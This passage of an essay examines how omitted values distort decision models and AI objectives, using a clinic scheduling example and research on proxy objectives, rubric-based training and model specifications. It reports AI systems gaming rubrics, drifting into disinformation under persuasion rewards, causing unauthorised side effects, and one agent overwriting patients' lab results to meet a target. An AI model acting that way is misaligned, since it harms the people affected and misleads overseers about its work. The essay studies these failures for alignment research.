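Tobacco scored 26, cannabis 20 and ecstasy 9. The finding that alcohol was more harmful than heroin attracted the most attention, and it depends on the seven criteria for harm to others. Alcohol would have come fourth on harm to users alone.

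Critics objected that the model left out the benefits of drugs and the effects of drug policy. Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Carolyn Coulson argued in *Addiction* in 2011 that a ranking of harmfulness was the wrong basis for deciding how the law should treat each drug. Alcohol does much of its damage because so many people drink it, and they drink it partly because it is legal and easy to buy. A score for alcohol's current harm therefore mixes the effects of the substance with the effects of the law.

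A government choosing between drug laws needs to know how much each would change the harm drugs cause. Suppose drug A has a harm score of 70 and drug B has 20. Stricter rules would lower A's score by 2 points, because people would mostly ignore them, and B's by 8. If the rules cost the same to enforce, the government should start with B, although A does far more damage. Even an accurate ranking of drugs by harm cannot show this, because it compares drugs and the government is choosing between laws.

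The ranking of harm also leaves out benefits. Most people who drink alcohol do so because they enjoy it, and the trade provides jobs and taxes. Adding benefits would show which drugs do more harm than good, and the order could be quite different. But it would not correct the ranking of harm, because the benefits don't make alcohol less harmful.

Nutt, King and Phillips had acknowledged both limitations in their paper, writing that they had scored only harms, that drugs have some benefit for users, at least at first, and that availability and legal status affect many of the harms. Phillips has since described the model's purpose in a way that answers part of the criticism. He writes that decisions "do not appear in the model" because its aim was to provide information from experts to help other people make better decisions. He also says that it challenged Britain's system of drug classes,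 which was supposed to reflect how harmful drugs are.

This defence works for the challenge to the drug classes. If a government says that it classifies drugs by harm, a ranking of harm is a fair way to check. But the ranking doesn't show that the government should reclassify the drugs in the same order, because reclassifying a drug is a new policy and the model didn't include its effects. Many readers took the ranking as advice about the law anyway. The British government did not adopt it as the basis for its drug classes. Nutt and Phillips later took part in a similar exercise with experts from across Europe.

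### Comparing the omissions

| Omission | Did the builders declare it? | Could an outsider find it? | Would including it have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of rock types (US) | Yes, before the results | Yes | It would favour Hanford, but not Deaf Smith County |
| Non-fatal injuries (US) | Yes, with a test | Yes | Not in the full model, but possibly once the Secretary set cost aside |
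| Consent of the states (US) | No | Yes, from the definition of the scales | Unclear, but it might have led to other options |
| Cost (UK) | Yes, by calling the objectives non-financial | Yes | Only if the leading option cost much more than its rivals |
| Ethical questions without a score (UK) | Yes, as a separate strand | Partly, since members weighed them in discussion | Probably not the preference for disposal, but they helped to shape the conditions |
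| Benefits of drugs | Yes | Yes | Not the ranking of harm, but perhaps a ranking of benefit against harm |
| Effects of drug policy | Yes | Yes | The model would have needed laws as its options |

In these cases, the omission was fairly easy to find, but its effect was much harder to work out. An outsider can see from a list of objectives that consent or cost is missing. To tell whether the omission matters, she also needs to know how far the best option leads, what trade-offs lie behind the weights, and roughly how the options differ on the missing objective. The American report contains most of this information, so a reader can calculate from its tables, forty years later, that Hanford's place depended on almost ignoring cost. A reader could not do the same for a concern that the British committee's members weighed only in discussion.

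Several of the omissions also came from the choice of options. The American model scored single sites, although the decision was about sets of three, and the drug model scored substances, although the critics were interested in laws. Adding an objective to either model would not have solved the problem, because sets of sites and laws were not among the options being scored.

The choice of Hanford departed furthest from a model's result, mainly because the Secretary dropped cost as an objective after the scoring. Checking the list of objectives for completeness would not have caught this, since cost was on the list. Readers could see the change only because the Secretary published his reasons alongside the model.

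Three cases cannot show how common such omissions are. These models are famous because they were controversial and their builders published widely on them, so the builders probably declared more of their omissions than most do. A selection like this would miss a model that stayed in a company's files and whose builders left out a value without saying so. The cases are not independent either, since Phillips worked on two of them and Keeney, whose book all three drew on, worked on the other. The cases also cannot show that declaring an omission leads to a better decision. That would require comparing similar decisions made with and without a declaration, and neither country has yet built a repository for its most dangerous waste by either route.

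## Why an omission matters more when an AI system searches for the options

The people who built those three models knew which options they were comparing. An analyst who drops an attribute also relies on having seen the options, so that she can check that they hardly differ on it. She can't check this if an AI system will produce the options later. The system looks for whatever scores best on the objectives it has, and may find an option far outside the range she considered.

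### A fourth schedule for the clinic

The clinic manager could safely drop transport because 40 to 42 patients per 1,000 missed care under each of her three staff schedules. Suppose she now asks an AI system to devise the best schedule it can for the two remaining objectives, waiting time and overtime cost, weighted in their old proportions (0.55 to 0.40). It proposes schedule D, with a wait of 12 days and overtime of $64,000 a month. D scores 0.90 on both objectives and so 0.90 overall, compared with 0.66 for schedule B, her original choice.

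D might achieve this by moving most appointments to the early morning, before the buses start. Staff would finish within their normal hours, which would save overtime. Patients who couldn't get there would drop out of the queue, which would shorten the wait for everyone else. The system's objective rewards the shorter queue and doesn't penalise any of this.

In the manager's full model, with the original weights, D earns 0.855 from waiting and cost. If *p* patients per 1,000 miss care under D, its value is

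$$V(D) = 0.855 + 0.05 \times \frac{42 - p}{2}$$

| Patients per 1,000 who miss care under D | Score on waiting and cost | Value, all three attributes | Place among the four schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.91 | First |
| 49 | 0.90 | 0.68 | First, just ahead of B |
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.41 | Last |
| 90 | 0.90 | −0.35 | Last |

D beats B, which is worth 0.675, only while *p* is below about 49. The manager can't tell from the listed figures which row applies. Twelve days and $64,000 both lie within the ranges of the original three schedules, so neither looks extreme. She can also no longer rely on the rule that an objective can't change the choice if its weight is smaller than the lead. That rule assumes that no option can be more than one full range better than another, and with 90 patients missing care, D is 25 ranges worse than B on transport.

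The value of −0.35 assumes that each extra patient matters as much outside the old range as inside it, but the manager only said what it was worth to go from 42 patients to 40. She might care less about each further patient, or more if 90 meant that a whole neighbourhood went without a doctor. The ranking of B above D is much more reliable than the exact value. D's advantage over B on waiting and cost is 0.23, but 50 more patients miss care under D, so D would still lose unless she valued those patients, on average, at less than a fifth of her original figure.

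A human planner could also propose D, but would probably draw up only a handful of schedules and might well know when the buses run. An AI system can try thousands of schedules and keep the one with the highest score.

### What happens to attributes that share resources

How far such a loss can go depends partly on whether the attributes compete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked this out for a simplified world:

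1. The state of the world has *L* attributes that a person cares about, and she wants more of each.
2. A constraint limits which states are possible. Raising any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows, so the attributes share resources.
3. She gives a robot (their word for any AI system) a *proxy objective*, an incomplete goal that it optimises in place of what she wants. It covers only *J* attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*.
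4. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and pushes the proxy objective as high as it can go.

If this process settles, every unlisted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower an unlisted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise a listed one, so the process would not have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The designers list only revenue and engagement, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. The table follows one possible path, with an invented starting point.

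| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.8 | 2.0 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimisation raises utility, because revenue and engagement started low and the designers do value them. After the second row, every further gain in the proxy objective lowers utility. Over the last half point or so of gain in the proxy objective, utility falls by about three and a half points. Designers who watched only the proxy objective would see steady progress throughout.

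In this example the loss stops at 14.1, because pushing diversity below zero would free no more attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which utility can instead fall arbitrarily low. First, for any level of utility, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns can ensure this, if the benefit from each further unit of resource spent on an attribute shrinks towards zero. Second, an unlisted attribute must be able to fall far enough. When both conditions hold, complete optimisation ends in a bad state whichever attributes the person lists and whatever path the robot takes, as long as she leaves at least one out.

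Whether the result can fall "as low as one likes" therefore depends on how bad the missing attribute can get. At the clinic, the loss has a limit, which is reached when every patient misses care. By the manager's valuation, that limit is a score of about −23, compared with 0.675 for her best original schedule.

Conversely, the theorem also shows that if the set of acceptable states is not compact, a robot can optimise some incomplete objective without limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

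### Two remedies in the same model

One remedy is to make the robot hold every unlisted attribute at its current level. Any gain in the proxy objective is then a real gain, provided the objective assigns the listed attributes the same value as the person does. The clinic's system could search only schedules under which 40 patients per 1,000 miss care, which rules out most versions of D.

This remedy can also block improvements. In the recommendation example, any gain in revenue or engagement has to take attention from diversity or well-being. With those two fixed at 6.8, total utility would stay at 17.6 and never reach 20. A bigger practical problem is that the robot's reward has to refer to the full state of the world, including a large and unknown set of things nobody listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is hard to do reliably.

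The other remedy is to keep updating the objective. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and then keeps the proxy objective, replaces it or switches the robot off. Regular checks are not enough by themselves, because a wasteful robot could ruin an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain before the first check. In the worst case, therefore, she does best to switch the robot off immediately.

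If the robot wastes nothing, however, the person setting its objective can gain by listing the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the utility gained per unit of resource at the current state. The designers' original list was right by this standard, since revenue and engagement each started with a sensitivity of 0.25, and diversity and well-being with 0.07. Once all four attributes reach 5.0, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. The gain is guaranteed only for small changes, so the robot must change the world slowly compared with how often she checks, and it must not interfere with her ability to change its objective. She can reach the best possible state by combining the two remedies and listing only the most and least sensitive attributes in each round, given some further assumptions about the shapes of the utility and the constraint.

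All of this assumes that the person knows every attribute and how much each one currently matters to her, and that her only difficulty is getting them into the objective. That assumption fits designers who left out diversity because it was hard to measure, but not a clinic where nobody has thought about the buses. The clinic's manager could check D every week, see a short wait and a low overtime bill, and find nothing to correct.

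### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

An objective can also go wrong by including too much, such as a means as well as the end it serves. A car buyer who counts both side bars and the injuries they prevent makes this mistake only once, but an AI system that acts repeatedly can keep collecting credit for the means without ever achieving the end.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out in a world with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward. From there it can reach a means state, where it receives a reward of −1 each step. From the means state it can reach the end state, which gives a large reward *M*. It then returns to the common state, where it is usually stuck for a long time.

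Suppose *M* is 100 and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 a step. Now suppose the designer, to encourage progress, changes the reward for the means from −1 to 5. Under the new reward, the cycle earns about 1.03 a step and staying at the means forever earns 5 a step, so the agent stays there. By the designer's real standard, it loses 1 at every step, the worst result possible in this world.

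The general version uses a proxy reward that mixes the true reward *r* of a state with the value *V*<sub>\*</sub> of being there, which includes everything the state is likely to lead to:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

Shifting or rescaling the whole reward makes no difference. For any fixed amount of mixing *β* above zero, the agent gets stuck at the means if *M* is large enough and the end is hard enough to revisit.

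Marklund and colleagues also show how this mixture can arise unintentionally. Designers often have a system learn a reward from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy. A common learning method assumes that people compare short sequences only by the rewards within them. If people compare single steps and also consider where each one leads, the method learns *V*<sub>\*</sub> instead of *r*, even with unlimited data.

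The theorem covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general one to future work. They expect trouble when the end is hard to revisit and the means is easy to revisit but unrewarding in itself. Something like this happened in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues. An agent learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward based on human feedback climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. A more worrying case is a hypothetical AI therapist that treats compulsive handwashing. Therapists ask patients to resist the urge for a minute and then for longer. A system that earns reward for each short success, and none once the patient is cured, might keep the patient on one-minute exercises.

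### How much a safe objective would have to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to put into an objective to avoid these problems. They consider objectives that reward an outcome, such as curing a disease, however the agent brings it about, and assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns what it can achieve. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, which they set no higher than what an agent could achieve with no knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes. In the cases they have in mind, such an agent is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over.

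Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about the designer's wishes that the objective must contain to avoid catastrophe:

$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

Here *v* is the threshold, and *q* is slightly above what a capable agent would achieve on average by pursuing an objective unrelated to the designer's. *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. The smaller *p* is, the more alternatives the objective has to cover, because most of the good outcomes it identifies will be unattainable.

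Whether the minimum is achievable depends on *v*, *q* and *p*. With *v* at 0.5, *q* at 0.001 and *p* at one in a million, it is about four million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues, however, treat an outcome for a coding agent as the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of them.

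The theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about how good any other is. This is untrue of most human wishes, since a manager who objects to 90 patients missing care will also object to 91. A second theorem allows for groups of equally good outcomes. Marklund and colleagues still expect the required information to be enormous, because all the outcomes in a group may be unattainable. That seems doubtful for broad groups. There are many ways to run a clinic so that fewer than 49 patients in 1,000 miss care, and a capable system could usually find one.

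A more encouraging result is that, however little information the designer can supply, there is some objective that does better than acting without knowledge when it is optimised to a limited degree, provided that some uninformed ways of acting are better than others. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right degree. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether the catastrophe could be avoided by updating the objective while the agent works, which is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy. Their result about catastrophe therefore counts against writing an objective once and never revising it, but doesn't rule out that remedy.

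### When more searching still helps

None of these theorems shows that a more thorough search always makes an omission worse. Extending the earlier calculation for dropped objectives gives a rough idea of when it does. With *s* again for the relative size of the omitted part and *ρ* for its correlation with the listed part, an option whose listed part is worth *x* has an expected full value of

$$\mathrm{E}[V \mid x] = x\,(1 + s\rho)$$

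A longer search finds an option with a higher *x*. The expected full value also rises if the omitted part is unrelated to the listed part, or if the two parts are equally large and their correlation is −0.6. A longer search lowers the expected full value only when *sρ* is below −1, for example when the omitted part is twice as large as the listed part and the correlation is −0.6. In that case, the option with the highest *x* has an expected full value of −0.17 in a search of three options and −0.65 in a search of a thousand, in units of the typical size of the listed part.

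This account is more optimistic than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's because it keeps the correlation fixed. When attributes share resources, the correlation can change during the search, as it did for the recommendation system. Early on, there may be slack, so a better schedule can reduce both waiting and cost. Once the slack is gone, further gains require giving up some of another attribute, and giving up an unlisted one doesn't lower the score.

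### What language models lose when a rubric is incomplete

Recent experiments with *rubrics* test this on real systems. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular question. One model answers the question, a second model, the grader, marks which criteria the answer meets, and training adjusts the first model so its answers earn more points. This is in effect the additive value model, with every possible answer as an option.

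In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions in this way, with a reliable grader. Three leading models compared its answers from before and after the training. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they had the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

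About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 per cent to correctness or to things it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this imbalance is consistent with the losses but doesn't prove what caused them. They also ran each version of the training only once.

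*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar reversal but attributes much of it to adding up the points. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its score on the kind of criteria used in training from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on held-out criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care. When points are added up, a model can make up for missing the crucial decision by including easy extras, such as a reminder to drink water.

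The researchers then kept every criterion word for word but gave credit only when all the criteria in a group held. This recovered about a third of the loss, while limiting the length of the answers recovered almost nothing. The method of combining criteria therefore matters, but these results don't rule out the omissions as a cause. Even the best regrouping reached only 36.8, well below the untrained model, and the reward still lacked the physicians' criteria. A model can probably sacrifice whatever the reward omits, and how much it gains by doing so probably depends on how the criteria are added up.

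A listed quality can suffer too if few criteria cover it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for chat answers into five broad qualities and found that each question's rubric covered only two to five of them across the subjects studied. As the total score rose, scores on the few criteria for conciseness fell. This resembles splitting bias, because when a rubric has ten criteria for accuracy and one for brevity, their relative importance depends largely on the number of criteria. When Xia and colleagues compared answers on each quality separately and weighted the qualities equally, the average result late in training was 72.5 on a standard chat test, compared with 67.4 for the ordinary rubric. Equal weights are also a value judgement, but a visible one. The ordinary rubric still improved on the untrained model's 61.8, so an incomplete objective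 can do more good than harm.

Other results also suggest that the loss is not inevitable. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that the equivalent score for appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing, and could not fully explain why.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The reward depended on the audience's choices and not on truthfulness, although the prompts asked the models to be truthful. Harmful content increased in nine-tenths of the comparisons. In one comparison, the share of a model's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. But for the other model it fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent, even as its posts became more popular. In one of the sales tests, misleading pitches rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent while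 the model's success rate hardly changed, so the added dishonesty can't have helped much. Leaving truthfulness out of the reward clearly left it unprotected, but training did not always reduce it.

Stopping the training early would have helped with the chat answers, which improved before they got worse, but in the medical experiment much of the damage came within the first 50 of 300 training steps. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored the physicians' score only when it was strong enough to stop the learning as well.

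Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal, based on the model's own probabilities, for deciding when to stop training. It worked well for detecting when a weak grader had stopped being useful. With the strong grader, the signal kept improving to the end of training, although the judges without a rubric preferred the original model. The signal measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

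### Concerns that a model has already learned

The score of 54.1 before the rubric training also shows that the model already met many criteria nobody had given it. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing and then from further training in how to behave, so an unlisted concern may start with some weight, whereas in the clinic's formula it starts with none.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, suggest that these unstated concerns influence what agents do, but not reliably. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 201 office tasks and 11 leading models. The agents caused side effects the user had not authorised in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In most runs, then, they avoided such side effects without a complete list of what to protect.

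Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, set a harder test. Each of their 205 scenarios contained an unstated requirement, such as a need for privacy or accessibility, that an agent could discover by looking around. The best of 16 models passed only 48.3 per cent of them. The two results are compatible, because leaving a file untouched is easier than working out that a user needs large print.

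An AI agent under pressure to reach a target can disregard even a concern stated in its prompt. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in 40 situations where the prompt gave a performance target and the rules, but the target did not take the rules into account. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model treated the laboratory results of the other 25 as probable "data entry errors" and overwrote them.

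Across 12 models, the share of runs with serious violations ranged from none in 80 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20. So two systems with the same written objective can treat the same concern very differently. These figures don't show how often violations happen in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues designed the situations to tempt the agents.

Such a system may therefore give an unlisted concern some weight, but the person who wrote the objective didn't choose that weight and doesn't know what it is. Suppose the clinic's system gives missed care a fifth of the weight that the manager does. It would reject schedule D if 90 patients per 1,000 missed care, but it would choose D over B at any figure below 86, whereas the manager would want D only below about 49. If the figure were between 49 and 86, she would get a schedule she would have turned down, and she couldn't tell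 this from its waiting time or cost.

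## Writing an AI objective so that omissions are noticed

The clinic manager could have caught the problem with schedule D if somebody had been counting the patients who missed care. Her reason for leaving transport out held only for her three original schedules. She can adapt decision analysts' methods so that someone notices when such a reason no longer holds:

1. *Gather concerns from each affected group.* The manager asks patients with cars, patients who come by bus, nurses and receptionists for their own lists before they see anyone else's, including a language model's draft.
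2. *Separate ends from means.* She asks why each item matters. Full appointment books matter because patients get treated, so the system should earn nothing for the bookings themselves.
3. *Keep an exclusion record.* This is a written list of the values she considered and left out, with the reason for each and the range she assumed.
4. *Measure the excluded attributes anyway.* They carry no weight, so the system gains nothing by improving the figure instead of the thing it measures.
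5. *Set the level at which the objective must be reopened,* before the system has proposed anything.
6. *Name who may reopen it.* At least one of these people should come from the group that would bear the loss.

Researchers have tried parts of this on AI systems. Anthropic has trained a model on principles gathered from the public. The experiments with medical rubrics in effect measured excluded attributes, because they used physicians' criteria that played no part in training to show how far the answers had deteriorated. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mathematical model supports revising an objective at intervals. A theorem also addresses the danger of rewarding means, though the remedy of asking why each item matters comes from decision analysis. The exclusion record, the reopening level and the named person are inferences from decision analysis and from the public cases, where readers could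 find omissions because the builders had declared them.

### One entry in the clinic's record

The manager's entry for transport might look like this. The survey and the patients' representative are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value left out | Patients should not miss care because they have no transport |
| Who raised it | Patients' group |
| Reason | Schedules A, B and C differ by only two patients per 1,000. B leads by 0.075 without transport, and transport could change that by at most 0.05. |
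| Assumed range | 40 to 42 patients per 1,000 |
| Value of a change | 0.025 for each patient per 1,000, or $2,500 a month in overtime |
| Seriousness | High under every schedule, since at least 40 patients per 1,000 miss care |
| Measure | Monthly telephone survey of 2,000 registered patients, whether or not they have booked |
| Reopen before a schedule starts | If anyone predicts a figure below 40 or above 42 |
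| Reopen after it starts | If the survey figure exceeds 40 plus the schedule's lead over B on waiting and cost, divided by 0.025 |
| Who may reopen | The manager or the patients' representative, without the other's consent |
| In the meantime | The clinic uses schedule B |

The check before a schedule starts is more useful because it can prevent the harm. Once transport is on the record, a receptionist can compare the proposed appointment times with the bus timetable. A prediction below 40 also triggers a review of the objective, since a schedule that gets many more patients to the clinic might deserve a higher score than the system can give it.

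The later check uses a formula because the manager can tolerate more missed care from a schedule that saves more time and money. Schedule D leads B by 0.23 on waiting and cost, so its level is 40 + 0.23/0.025, or about 49. For a schedule that leads by only 0.05, the level is 42.

A level that close to the normal figure is unreliable because the survey has a sampling error. If 41 patients per 1,000 miss care, a survey of 2,000 people will give a figure above 42 in about 40 per cent of months, but above 49 in only about 4 per cent. If the true figure rises to 60, the survey will give a figure above 49 in about 98 per cent of months. For schedules with a small lead, the clinic would need a much larger survey or have to rely on the timetable.

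The survey also has to include people without appointments, because some patients will stop trying to book under schedule D. The number of missed appointments could then fall even as more people go without care.

Thirty entries like this one would be expensive and would often produce false alarms. If each has a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm each month and the chances are independent, there will be at least one in about two months out of three. The manager should therefore measure the excluded values that the system could change a lot. An excluded preference about the colour of the waiting room needs no survey, because a scheduling system cannot change the colour.

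The record can include only values that somebody has considered. To notice any others, the clinic depends on the first step and on giving people a way to complain about anything not on the record.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

For the AI systems that most people use, the closest thing to a written objective is a *model specification*, in which a developer describes how its models should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) says that little independent guidance exists for writing one, and notes eight open problems.

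OpenAI rewrote its specification, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 and grouped the guidance under five broad values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. A patient who can't reach the clinic before the buses start is one of the people affected, but the label "care" won't lead anyone to count her.

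OpenAI acknowledges the gaps in its models' instructions and wants models to use good judgement "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that extends this approach to OpenAI's own instructions, including the Spec itself. When a model expects that a user might not endorse a request on reflection, it should check. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes.

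The rewrite also shows how a value can drop out of a specification. Earlier versions had sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious". OpenAI removed most of this material and called the change retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a style. OpenAI also moved the principle of controlling side effects from the root level, which users and developers cannot override, to a level that users can override. A changelog records that move, and anyone can find the other changes by comparing the two versions. An exclusion record would add OpenAI's assumption behind each change (perhaps that "care" already covers kindness) and what would show that assumption to be wrong.

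Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), relies more on explanation. It gives Claude, the company's model, considerations to weigh and the reasons behind them, along with a few fixed prohibitions. It is the final authority on Anthropic's intentions for its general models, though some specialised models do not fully fit it. Askell and colleagues expect parts of it to look mistaken later and plan to revise it. Where the text leaves a question open, they want Claude to follow the interpretation that makes the document most coherent.

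Both companies therefore rely mainly on the model's judgement to handle unlisted concerns, and correct the document when they or their critics find a gap. Anthropic also promises to report, in documents such as its system cards, where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended. These reports can reveal failures to follow the constitution, but not necessarily omissions from it.

### What members of the public have added

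The best-known attempt to let outsiders write a specification is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports that about 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements on how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers turned the results into a constitution of 75 clauses.

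About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution at the time. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public one was about as good at language and mathematics as the other and showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution because the exercise had shown that one was missing.

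*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the results as a step towards more democratic alignment, but objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, since the chosen principles also govern the model when people who rejected them use it. Voting can also remove a concern that participants raised when the statements were collected. The 38,252 votes come to about 34 per statement. Suppose a problem affects 2 per cent of people. About 20 of the 1,000 participants would have it, so there is a good chance one would mention it. But 34 voters would include, on average, fewer than one person with the problem, so the statement would survive only if people without the problem supported it. The organisers of such a vote could keep the rejected statements in an exclusion record, with the reason for each.

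OpenAI reported a different kind of exercise in 2025, in which more than 1,000 people in several countries ranked and commented on possible answers to prompts that raised questions of value. OpenAI then compared their preferences with the Model Spec and changed some passages as a result. Neither company's exercise asked people what harm a particular system might do to them, so a bus passenger could vote for all 75 clauses without thinking about early appointments.

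Who rates a model's answers also matters. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* compares versions of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on feedback from different selections of raters. Another model ranked the versions' answers against the 75 public clauses. The version trained on a panel drawn to resemble American adults came first, ahead of the one trained on all the raters. Since Americans had also written the clauses, this result mainly shows that a representative panel moves a model towards the views of the population it represents.

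*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes doing this in repeated rounds, where participants draft, test, criticise and refine a constitution for a national AI model. Repeating the process would help with concerns that only appear once people have used the system.

### Testing a specification with conflicting cases

A specification's weaknesses often appear only when two of its values conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues created such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had shown in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which the paired values conflicted. For example, one user wants a paragraph telling the company's board, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs.

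Twelve models answered more than 300,000 of these requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it) and placed every model's answer on the scale. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of the time. All five failed the check in 0.7 per cent of the cases where they mostly agreed with one another, and in 9.7 per cent of the cases where they disagreed most. Five different answers that all fail suggest a fault in the Spec, and the researchers did find contradictions and ambiguities in it when they read such cases. In other cases, very different answers all passed, so the Spec gave little guidance about which was better. The three models that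 did the checking agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, which makes the exact percentages uncertain but is also a sign of ambiguous wording.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, looked for contradictions in the text of the Model Spec itself, as it stood before the October rewrite. They divided it into 405 rules and grouped related ones. They then asked a language model to describe concrete situations in which two rules of equal authority applied and no answer could satisfy both. The model reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five, at a cost of $11.12 each. In one, a user asks the model to add comments to some code and return only the code, but the code contains a syntax error. Under one rule, the model must not make changes the user did not request, and under another, code should run.

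These methods are good at finding conflicts between values that someone has already listed. Zhang and colleagues' method uses 3,307 values, far more than a typical specification contains. But their sample covered less than 3 per cent of the possible pairs, and it could not include a value that Claude had never shown. Disagreement between models also does not reveal a concern that all of them ignore.

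*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes the closest of these methods to a reopening step. Models from several companies apply the same written definitions to real conversations. When the models disagree, an AI tool traces the disagreement to a section of the text and drafts a correction, which a person reviews. This process is triggered by disagreement about wording. An exclusion record would also need to be reopened when the world changes, because all the models could agree that schedule D meets its objective.

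### Systems that treat their objective as incomplete

Instead of completing the objective, designers can build a system that expects it to have gaps. *Inverse reward design*, from a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, does this by treating the stated objective as evidence about what the designer wants. The system assumes that she chose an objective that works well in the situations she had in mind:

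$$P(\text{stated objective} \mid \text{true objective}) \;\propto\; e^{\beta U}$$

Here *U* is how good the resulting behaviour would be in those situations, judged by the true objective, and *β* is how reliably designers choose well. The system uses Bayes' rule to infer a range of possible true objectives from the stated one. It then prefers actions that are acceptable under most or all of them.

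Suppose the clinic's system considers three possible values for each patient per 1,000 who misses care: 0, 0.025 and 0.10. B is the best of the manager's three schedules under all three values, and it also scores best when transport is left out of the objective. The system therefore learns almost nothing from her omission about how much transport matters to her. If the three values are equally likely, their average is about 0.042. With 90 patients missing care, schedule D would lose about 2.1 on transport and gain only 0.23 on waiting and cost, so the system rejects it.

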